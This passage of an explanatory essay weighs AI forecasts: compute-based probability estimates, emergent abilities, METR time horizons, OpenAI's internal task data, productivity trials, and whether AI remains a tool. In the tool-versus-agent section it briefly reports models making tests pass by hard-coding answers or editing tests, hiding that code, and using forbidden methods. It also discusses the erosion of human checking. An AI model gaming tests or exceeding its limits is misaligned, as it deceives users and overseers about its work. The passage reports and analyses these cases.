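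If the starting point is 10^30, 15 orders of magnitude remain and the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. If it is 10^26, the chance is 3/19, or 16%. Erdil uses 20% and halves it in case the model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running it.

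The even spread is meant to express ignorance, but it strongly affects the answer. The table keeps his three orders of magnitude, starts at 10^30 and leaves out the halving.

| Assumption about the compute needed | Chance of success by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Even spread up to 10^45 (Erdil) | 20% |
| Even spread up to 10^38 | 38% |
| Probability falls steadily towards 10^45 | 36% |
| Probability rises steadily towards 10^45 | 4% |
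| Even spread over FLOP, not orders of magnitude | about one in a trillion |

The last row shows that there is more than one way to represent having "no idea". Spreading the probability evenly over FLOP sounds just as neutral, but it implies 90% confidence that the answer lies in the final order of magnitude. Nobody has grounds for that confidence. The other rows are all defensible. Human researchers search more cleverly than evolution did, which favours the lower end of the range. But developers spend much of their compute on training and running models with known methods, so the total overstates how much searching they have done.

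Another weakness of the formula is that it counts only success or failure, so its estimate doesn't reflect whether models are getting closer. By the end of 2026, developers had probably gone through about one of the three orders of magnitude. If they still haven't found the algorithm, the even spread gives 2/14, or 14%, for the rest of the decade, down from 20%. But METR's time horizons grew more than tenfold in the same period, and a forecaster who has seen that growth has good reason to raise the estimate.

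Erdil's calculation therefore can't justify choosing 10% over, say, 4% or 30%. But given the calculation, anyone who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 well under 1% has to explain why nearly all the probability belongs in the distant orders of magnitude.

Erdil also uses this approach to predict the order in which abilities will arrive. He expects AI to match people first at tasks where it has plenty of data and human brains have no especially efficient method. Evolution had a very long time to improve sight and movement but very little to improve scientific reasoning, so he expects AI to match people at science earlier than the study behind Acemoglu's 20% implies. Acemoglu also expects physical work such as manufacturing and construction to take longer, because of the limits of robotics. They disagree about office work that takes judgement, which Acemoglu puts among the slow cases.

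### How sudden abilities appear

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while larger ones suddenly did well. They defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and larger models have. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the small models' scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Scores that gave credit only for a completely correct answer jumped, while scores that gave partial credit rose smoothly for the same models.

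If a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent, then the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 50.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 97.5% | 28.2% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

On a 50-step task where every step must succeed, raising a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 90% is a large improvement that hardly anyone would notice, because the model still fails almost every time. A further rise to 99% turns a useless system into one that usually succeeds. If developers halve the error rate per step every year, starting from 10%, success on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 53% in three years. Real agents need less accuracy per step than this because they can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes.

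A tester who measures single steps can anticipate the jump while the score for the whole task is still near zero. But the tester has to know what the steps are, which is much easier for long multiplication than for running a department. The jump is also still real for users, despite Schaeffer's argument, because they care about finished work and get no value from a program that is 90% correct but doesn't run.

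Later research found that some abilities appear abruptly during training, whatever the scoring rule. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines simple language tasks such as copying a string of characters and continuing a pattern. A model's attention patterns determine which earlier words it uses to produce the next one. Each ability appeared when the model learned at least one particular attention pattern, and the timing varied with the random numbers that training started from. When the researchers transplanted the learned patterns into an earlier version of the model, that version gained the ability before training would have produced it. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more often.

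For these tasks, there is no exact size at which models gain an ability. Of two models with the same size and design, one may gain it and the other not because of their random starting points, so a forecaster can only give a probability that rises with size. But these tasks are very simple, and a complex ability might depend on so many patterns that the randomness averages out.

Claims of sudden abilities need checking even when the scoring is sound. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that such claims depend on the ability being really new and general, on simpler models lacking it, and on the model not drawing on memorised training data. A change of method can also cause a jump. Erdil's example is the leap in mathematics scores when developers began letting models use more compute while answering. Smooth curves fitted to earlier models did not predict that leap, and he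 expects many more like it over ten years.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

If an ability depends on some internal change in a model, researchers could watch for that change. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a goal for future work. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls fairly smoothly during training. If researchers could find the loss levels at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear, developers could prepare tests before a model reaches those levels.

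Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points, and tried to predict when each would learn induction, which means noticing that a sequence has occurred before and continuing it the same way. Since the models had identical settings, the best earlier method predicted the same moment for all of them. Howe instead watched for an internal component that looks back at the previous word, which a model needs before it can do induction. The models formed this component in almost the same order as they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The warning typically came 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the training.

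He then tried to make his own method fail by building an artificial language in which looking at the previous word was useful for reasons other than induction. The ten models he trained on it had no way to learn induction, but all ten formed the component, so a forecaster relying on it alone would have raised ten false alarms. A stricter rule, which combined the component with other parts of the mechanism, produced none.

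Howe limits his claim to small models and to specific abilities whose precursors researchers already understand. Nobody has identified such precursors for running a company or designing a weapon. Even if the method worked on frontier models, warning of 15% of a training run would be 15 days in a 100-day run. That would give a developer time to prepare tests before finishing the model, but it wouldn't help a legislator writing a law for 2028.

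### Which level brings which ability

A rising trend doesn't show when a particular ability will arrive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone, but they don't give a date. A page on the book's website, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, explains why. Its example of a steady trend is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Forecasters can often extend such a trend for a year or two, but nobody knows which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of skill at chess, let alone to the power to kill everyone. People have to run the AI to find out. The trend may also measure progress towards something else altogether, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to early AI research in his first-step argument.

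The website's claim is too strong for abilities that models already have to some degree, because the ECI formula gives an expected benchmark score for each index level. But Epoch AI can estimate a benchmark's difficulty only when some models score above the floor. The index therefore gives no threshold for an ability that no model has shown, so the claim holds for those abilities, which are the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

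The missing threshold can affect a forecast far more than the growth rate does. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025. At 14 points a year, the frontier would reach about 169 by the end of 2026 and 197 by the end of 2028. Suppose AI can't run a purchasing department at 169, and a forecaster wants the chance that it will be able to by the end of 2028. The table gives that chance for three guesses about the threshold, each a range in which every score is equally likely.

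| Threshold lies between | Chance of the ability by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 170 and 200 | 90% |
| 170 and 250 | 34% |
| 190 and 300 | 6% |

If the index rose at 16.4 points a year instead, the middle forecast would go from 34% to 40%. Settling every dispute about recent growth would therefore change the forecast by a few points, while changing the range moves it from 6% to 90%.

The uncertainty weakens confident forecasts in both directions. Anyone who expects AI to replace purchasing departments by 2028 because the index is rising steadily is assuming a low threshold, while anyone who rules it out because today's models fail at the job is assuming a high one. Supporting either assumption would require evidence from the work itself, such as models starting to succeed at parts of the job or a tester finding the step that makes them fail.

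## From test scores to real work

Forecasters long had to guess from test scores how AI would perform in a workplace. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Agents do much worse on these tasks than on benchmarks, and people disagree about what the gap means for the trend.

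### What benchmark tasks leave out

Many of the tasks behind METR's time horizons come from a collection called HCAST. Its designers wrote instructions meant to be unambiguous and need little background, and gave every task a simple scoring formula. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* quotes their warning that most software work depends on earlier context that is hard to write down, and rarely comes in separate, fully specified pieces.

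In a benchmark, the task of adding a discount field to an order form would come with the field's name and permitted values, and software would check the result. An engineer doing the same job in a company might discover that the accounts department already records discounts somewhere else, ask who is allowed to grant them, and then persuade a colleague to approve the change. Each of these steps could take longer than writing the code.

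In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes through these and other differences that METR acknowledges. None of METR's original tasks involved working with or competing against other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and few were unforgiving of mistakes. An agent that breaks a program in a test environment can usually try again, but an employee who deletes a customer's records may not be able to.

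METR also scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while METR would score writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. Second Thoughts notes that METR's results were fairly consistent across the levels of messiness it tested. This is some evidence that a little messiness doesn't change the trend, but not that the trend holds in the upper half of the scale, where much professional work belongs.

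Success at work can be hard to define. Lee points out that goals may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did a task well. This affects training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning is hard to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. In METR's November 2026 update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

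The human times are another source of the gap, because METR compares agents with skilled people who are new to the project. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR rates at ten hours might then take an insider one hour, which is the figure that matters to a manager deciding whether to give the task to an agent.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. It describes some odd attempts to measure the gap, including simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government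 paperwork. These trials include complications that benchmarks leave out, but a single café can't show how often agents succeed at ordinary tasks.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI has many more tasks to count. Besides the rise from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, its November report gives the rate of unaided success on tasks of two to four hours, which went from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rates for particular kinds of work, some of which come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, were far apart:

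| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models (inference code) | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work therefore depends heavily on the job, so a forecaster can't apply the same correction to every score.

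These figures are less direct than they look. According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so the figures depend heavily on whether OpenAI counts assisted successes.

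OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. For example, if 10% of the tasks were monitoring and 90% were inference code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%, agents would complete 30% of all tasks. If researchers switched to 40% monitoring, the overall rate would rise to 47%, even though the agents were no better at either kind of task.

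The September report shows that use of agents grew notably between January and August in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work in the table that they do best. This shift could raise their success rate and make their improvement look too large. But researchers were also handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate and could make the improvement look too small if those tasks were harder. OpenAI could check how much the agents have improved by giving every new model the same sample of old tasks.

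### Naam's comparison

Arguing against the well-known graphs, Naam calculates from the company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He then estimates the 80% time horizons that the models' ECI scores would imply, using a rule of thumb that five points double the horizon. For OpenAI, the implied horizon is almost nine hours, 33 times as long as his figure for actual work at the company. For Google, it is 41 times as long.

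The percentages OpenAI published allow a rough check. For each month, we can draw the curve METR uses for time horizons through the two success rates, treating every task as if it had its group's middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
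| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure in the bottom row agrees with Naam's partly by luck. Because the published percentages are rounded, it could be anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes, and the calculation ignores every task shorter than two hours. The 50% horizons are more reliable because they are closer to the task lengths OpenAI reported. Even allowing for rounding, their doubling time stays between about four and six months.

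So the same four percentages support both camps. At 50% success, agents' performance on real research tasks has grown almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend, while at 80% it has hardly grown. The curve became flatter because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. The top row is encouraging for someone who wants to know how often a researcher will get useful work from an agent, but the bottom row is more relevant to anyone hoping to stop checking the agent's work.

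### How much the adjustments change

Naam's 16 minutes is higher than the figure OpenAI's data gives directly because he adjusted for the ambiguous or unsolvable tasks that researchers sometimes give agents, and for occasional failures of the agents' own tools. He says uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

An 80% horizon, however, is very sensitive to such failures. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour on clean tasks. The table shows what a company using this agent would measure if some of the company's requests, regardless of length, were impossible for anyone to complete.

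| Share of impossible requests | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 hours | 60 minutes |
| 5% | 4.4 hours | 43 minutes |
| 10% | 3.9 hours | 27 minutes |
| 15% | 3.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| 20% | 2.8 hours | none |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on very short tasks. Its 80% horizon shrinks to a fifth of its length, although its ability hasn't changed. If 20% are impossible, it has to complete every possible task, so the curve gives no 80% horizon. An error of a few percentage points in Naam's adjustment could therefore change his result substantially.

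Removing all of these failures would be wrong, though. A broken tool isn't the model's fault, but ambiguous requests are part of most jobs, and a good employee asks what they mean. An agent that guesses instead has failed at something an employer needs.

If insiders are 10 times as fast as newcomers and OpenAI's time estimates refer to insiders, then measuring human time in two different ways accounts for a factor of 10 in the 33-fold gap. That would leave a factor of 3.3 for everything else. Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* expected a gap of this kind, but he argues that 33 is much more than 10 and that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

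### A delay or a slower trend

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If time horizons on real work double every four months, as benchmark horizons have done recently, they will reach any given level about 20 months after benchmark horizons do. For a 100-fold gap, the delay is about 27 months. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already argued that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that do much of the software work that takes people days or weeks.

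Naam accepts this arithmetic, so his case against the forecasts depends on his further claim that the gap is widening. The next table shows when the 80% horizon would reach a work-month of 167 hours, counting from October 2026.

| 80% horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a work-month |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 9 hours (ECI projection) | 4 months | March 2028 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real tasks) | 4 months | November 2029 |
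| 16 minutes | 8 months | December 2032 |
| 16 minutes | 19 months | mid-2041 |

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's comparison to answer a critic who had inferred very short timelines from the METR and ECI trends. If real performance is behind test scores by a constant gap, the gap delays those timelines by 20 months. The comparison undermines them only if real performance is also growing more slowly, which can delay them by more than a decade.

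The gap between test scores and real work should stay about the same as models improve if it comes from measuring how long tasks take newcomers instead of insiders. But it could widen if it comes from training on checkable tasks, because developers would keep improving the abilities that benchmarks measure faster than the ones that messy work requires.

Naam's evidence for a widening gap is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But with a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have doubled only once in that period, and the table of impossible requests shows how easily a small change in the task mix could hide one doubling. OpenAI also updated its method between its two reports. A slower trend in highly reliable work is plausible, and the 19-month figure is consistent with it, but the 2041 date deserves little weight. Another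 year of data from the same method would be far more informative.

### From ability to output

Even a perfect measure of what agents can do on real tasks wouldn't show how much they change the economy. An employee may not use an agent well, or may produce more without the company producing more, and most companies may not have adopted the technology. Ability, individual output, company output and diffusion (the spread of a technology into ordinary use) are separate quantities, and they have grown at very different speeds.

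Whether an AI agent is useful for a job already depends on its cost as well as its ability. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on human workers produce the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took them around 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500.

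METR then let six models work on the contest alone, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with a total human effort worth around $250,000. The human costs are very uncertain, and METR didn't test the newest models. The models also started from a program that people had already optimised about 77 times, so the contest was a hard test of original research, and its results are a poor guide to how well the models do routine work.

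The best-known evidence on the output of people who work with AI is a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

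The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers also had an advantage because they knew their projects extremely well and held context that the AI lacked. Someone new to the same code might have saved time. The most durable result is the error in the developers' own estimates, because it shows that people can feel faster while working more slowly.

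METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these results unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI would have helped most were likely to be missing. Developers now valued the tools enough to make the experiment harder to run, even though neither interval rules out a slowdown.

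That history is a reason to be cautious about surveys at AI companies. At OpenAI, according to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In a larger survey, the median respondent said their team would give up 40% of its staff for three months to keep its coding agents. Both surveys asked people who like the tools to make hypothetical choices. Their answers show strong demand, which suggests the agents are of some use, but don't measure how much more research gets done.

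OpenAI's figures for activity rise much faster than its figures for results. In October, the typical researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, 11 times as much as in May, at a list price of $2,400. Over roughly the past year, the company's internal capability index rose at close to the pace of Epoch AI's index. Part of the benefit may come later, since models take months to build. OpenAI also expects the overall pace of research to lag behind its activity figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

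The same pattern appears outside AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work and nothing else changed. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it and dealing with users. Writing more code can also slow this other work, because there can be more code to review.

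AI use is spreading among businesses even more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that rate of six percentage points a year, half of all firms would use AI after another four years and eight months. If adoption instead follows an S-curve, with the odds of using AI growing at the same rate as in those eight months, reaching half would take about three years and four months. If benchmark time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double ten times in that shorter period.

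The share of firms that use AI can also understate or overstate how much AI is used. A large company and a corner shop each count as one firm, so the share of workers in firms that use AI could be well above 22%. But a firm can count as a user when a single employee drafts letters with a chatbot, which is very different from handing a day's work to an agent.

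## Whether advanced AI is still a tool

Drafting a letter with a chatbot and handing a day's work to an agent call for very different supervision, but people describe both as using a tool. Someone who says that AI is a tool may mean any of three things:

- Existing AI systems act only as their users direct. This is a description.
- Later AI systems will do the same. This is a prediction.
- People should use AI for human purposes, and a person or company should answer for what it does. This is a rule.

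The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the same distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defend all three claims. Each claim needs a different kind of support. Observing today's systems can confirm or refute the description. The prediction also needs a reason to think that developers can't or won't build anything else. The rule is a matter of ethics and law, and no experiment on an AI system could establish it.

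The word "AI" covers both today's systems and later ones, so people can easily slide from describing AI as a tool to predicting that it will remain one. Suppose a tax office that uses a chatbot to answer questions lists its AI risks for 2029. The list includes wrong answers, leaked personal data and misuse by staff, which are typical problems with a system that waits for a question. If agents are issuing refunds by 2029, the list will be missing the risk of refunds that nobody approved. The office left out that risk because it started from what "AI" means today, not because it predicted that it would have no such agents.

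Economic projections can go wrong in the same way. A forecaster who thinks of AI as a tool tends to imagine a worker using it, and so counts the time it saves each worker but not the jobs that no longer need a worker. Other people say AI should stay under human control and then plan as if it already were.

### Four tests of the description

To check whether the description fits a system, nobody has to settle whether the system has intentions. Four observations are a good start:

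1. Who chooses the intermediate steps? A tester can give the system a goal and count which decisions the user made and which the system made.
2. What does the system do when something blocks it? A tester can remove a file it needs and see whether it stops, reports the problem or finds another route. A thermostat keeps heating a room with an open window, but it only repeats one action. Finding a route that the user never suggested is stronger evidence of an agent.
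3. Does the system act outside its instructions? A tester can set an explicit limit and then check the record of what the system did. A wrong answer doesn't count, but an action that the user ruled out does.
4. Can anyone specify its behaviour in advance? A tester can write down what the system will do and compare that with what happens.

| | Calculator | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent in 2026 |
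|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate steps | The maker fixed them | It chooses the content of its answer | It chooses files, commands and their order |
| When blocked | Shows an error | Admits it can't answer, or invents something | Often tries another route |
| Outside instructions | Never, unless faulty | Can ignore an instruction, but produces only text | Sometimes takes forbidden actions |
| Behaviour specified in advance | Completely | In general terms | Only the goal and the limits of access |

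A chatbot is still a tool for most purposes, because it does nothing until someone writes to it, and a person has to act on its text before anything else happens. It is less like a tool in that it composes its own answers and may invent a reference even after the user told it to admit when it doesn't know.

The word "tool" fits a coding agent badly, because the agent chooses its own steps and sometimes breaks explicit limits. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol using methods that its tasks forbade, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects earlier cases. In one, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its model from early 2025, occasionally made a program pass its tests by writing in the expected answers or changing the tests. Some users complained that the model put such code in separate files, where they were less likely to notice it.

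Nobody can write out such an agent's behaviour beforehand. If it chooses among 20 commands at each of 30 steps, there are 20^30, or about 10^39, possible sequences. A developer can specify the goal, the files and commands the agent can use, and what must never happen, but has to run the agent to find out what it does within those limits.

Failing only the fourth test is weak evidence that a system is not a tool, since nobody can list a search engine's results in advance either. How a system does on the tests also depends on its harness and permissions, not just its model. The same model can answer questions in a chat window and run commands as an agent. Many coding agents can also be set to wait for approval before each command, which lets the user veto the steps the agent proposes.

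Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), object to describing AI systems as having more or less agency. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines, not a property inside a system, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the situation. In one study they cite, some people who talked with a chatbot treated it as an agent and others didn't. Their argument is a good reason not to add up the four results into an "agency score". It doesn't undermine the results themselves, because whether a program deleted a file its user had told it to keep doesn't depend on the observer.

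### The case for calling AI a tool

In *AI is not an agent*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and machines currently can't do this. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, since collaboration needs partners capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. She argues that both ideas move attention away from people, who should set the goals and stay in control.

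Harari and Margaryan could agree on every observation and still disagree about the word "agent". A coding agent can choose its own steps without reflecting on itself, so it is an agent in the sense measured by the four tests but not in Margaryan's sense. Her sense matters for deciding whether a machine can deserve blame. Someone who wants to know what the machine might do to a company's files needs the weaker sense. Margaryan also limits her claim to the systems of 2025 with the word "currently".

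Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very capable AI has only as much power as people give it, and their case doesn't depend on what minds are. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean they expect its effects to be small. They do expect those effects to come slowly, which would give people time to learn how to control AI. In slides about the essay, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products". They think a company can control a system without having a person approve every action. It can limit what the system has access to, monitor it, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other machines. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because a badly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

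This is the best argument for the prediction, because it gives a reason to expect later systems to stay under control even if they don't stay simple. But it assumes that the limits work and that companies will prefer them to faster results.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. A model condenses a huge body of text, much as a market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and both results are useful but imperfect. People see an agent behind the text partly because they have always passed on information through stories with invented characters.

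The comparison explains well where a model's knowledge comes from. It also draws attention to effects unrelated to rogue machines, such as a more uniform culture and the power of whoever owns the models. But markets and bureaucracies don't act only as a user directs. Farrell and colleagues give the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks relied on a few simplified indicators while trouble built up in the housing market. If AI resembles a bureaucracy, "tool" is a poor word for it, even if it has nothing like a mind.

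They also argued that adding data and computing power to current designs wouldn't turn large models into intelligent agents, though they saw no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't become one. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call it a "category error" to expect large models to grow into agents with motives of their own. Scaling alone may not produce such agents, but developers made coding agents by also building harnesses and using reinforcement learning to reward models for completed tasks. A forecast based only on more data and computing power leaves out other methods that developers will add.

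### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

People were arguing about the prediction long before chatbots became common. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the user to decide. He described tools and agents as programs with the same first step:

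- Tool: calculate which action would do best on a chosen measure, given the existing data. Then show the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
- Agent: calculate which action would do best on a chosen measure, given the existing data. Then carry it out.

If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can stop after the first step and display the result. Karnofsky thought such a tool would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, because people could inspect its reasoning and it would have no motive to deceive them. He also argued that because practically all existing software could run as a tool, a tool should be the default picture of artificial general intelligence.

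In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky had looked at an unrepresentative sample of software. People notice software that shows them options because they have to look at it, but most software acts without showing any. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without a person's approval. Programmers usually involve a person only where the person's judgement is worth the delay.

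He also doubted that displaying a plan would make it safe. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its reason for the move was a search through billions of possible sequences. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people couldn't confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers could require plans that users find understandable, but the AI would then search for explanations that users accept, and a misleading one might score better than an honest one.

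Language models partly support both sides. Developers built capable systems that only answer questions, as Karnofsky thought possible. Carrying out a command is also still a separate step, which the harness performs and a user can switch off. But a language model doesn't contain the open list of scored options that was meant to make Karnofsky's tool transparent. Its code doesn't state what it is trying to achieve, and its developers can't simply look up why it preferred one plan. A person who approves its suggestions often has to take them on trust, as Yudkowsky expected.

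### Why developers turn tools into agents

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power over rivals, and he answered that this called for security measures against reckless developers. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the pressure to build agents is much more ordinary, since customers would rather reach their destination without driving than get good advice about how to drive there.

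A person who approves each decision also slows the work down, and by Amdahl's law this limits the gains from faster AI. The table shows the effect on a job of 100 steps, assuming a person needs one minute to approve each step, or 20 minutes to check the finished job.

| | AI takes 10 seconds per step | AI takes 1 second per step |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every step | 117 minutes | 102 minutes |
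| Person checks the finished job | 37 minutes | 22 minutes |
| No check | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |

Compared with no check at all, approving every step makes the job take seven times as long with the slower AI and 61 times as long with the faster one. Checking only the finished job saves most of that time, but the check comes too late if a step did something irreversible.

A check can also prevent an expensive mistake. Suppose a check costs $1, the AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps, and the checker catches 80% of these. The check pays for itself if a mistake costs more than $125 (1 / (0.01 × 0.8)). If the AI improves and makes a serious mistake in only 0.01% of steps, the threshold rises to $12,500. A company that thinks only about cost will therefore first stop checking routine decisions where mistakes cost little, and will keep people checking longest where a mistake could be ruinous.

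The checker may also get worse. Branwen's example is chess played with computer help. At first the people chose most of the moves, and later they picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to work and which outside software to use should do better than one that takes a fixed input. An agent can also decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool if it learns when acting doesn't help. Later tests fit this argument, since models have often scored higher with larger token budgets or a better harness. But the argument supports actions like looking up a document more than actions like deleting a database. A developer could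 get much of the benefit from an agent that reads freely but can't change anything outside a sealed workspace.

### AI as a set of services

An AI system could be an agent with a narrow job, which would put it between a passive tool and an all-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to grow into a comprehensive set of services, such as translating, designing aircraft and proving theorems. Some services would be agents, but with limited tasks. Developers would also automate AI research piece by piece, so progress could speed up without any single system rewriting itself. He saw little practical reason to build one general agent with its own aims, because people value AI for the services it provides, and separate services are easier to test and check against one another.

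Drexler expected AI to take direct control of tactical matters, such as missile guidance and financial trading, because they require speed. He thought people would keep strategic decisions, where there is more time and mistakes do more harm. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so its users lose little by making the final choice. But Yudkowsky's objection about explanations applies here too, because a leader who can't judge the options isn't really making the decision.

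Drexler presented his model as both a description of what AI developers already do and a recommendation. He considered this fortunate because developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits their current practice. That advantage disappears if their practice changes. He admitted that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that someone would probably build unsafe agents unless others actively prevented it.

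### What companies built

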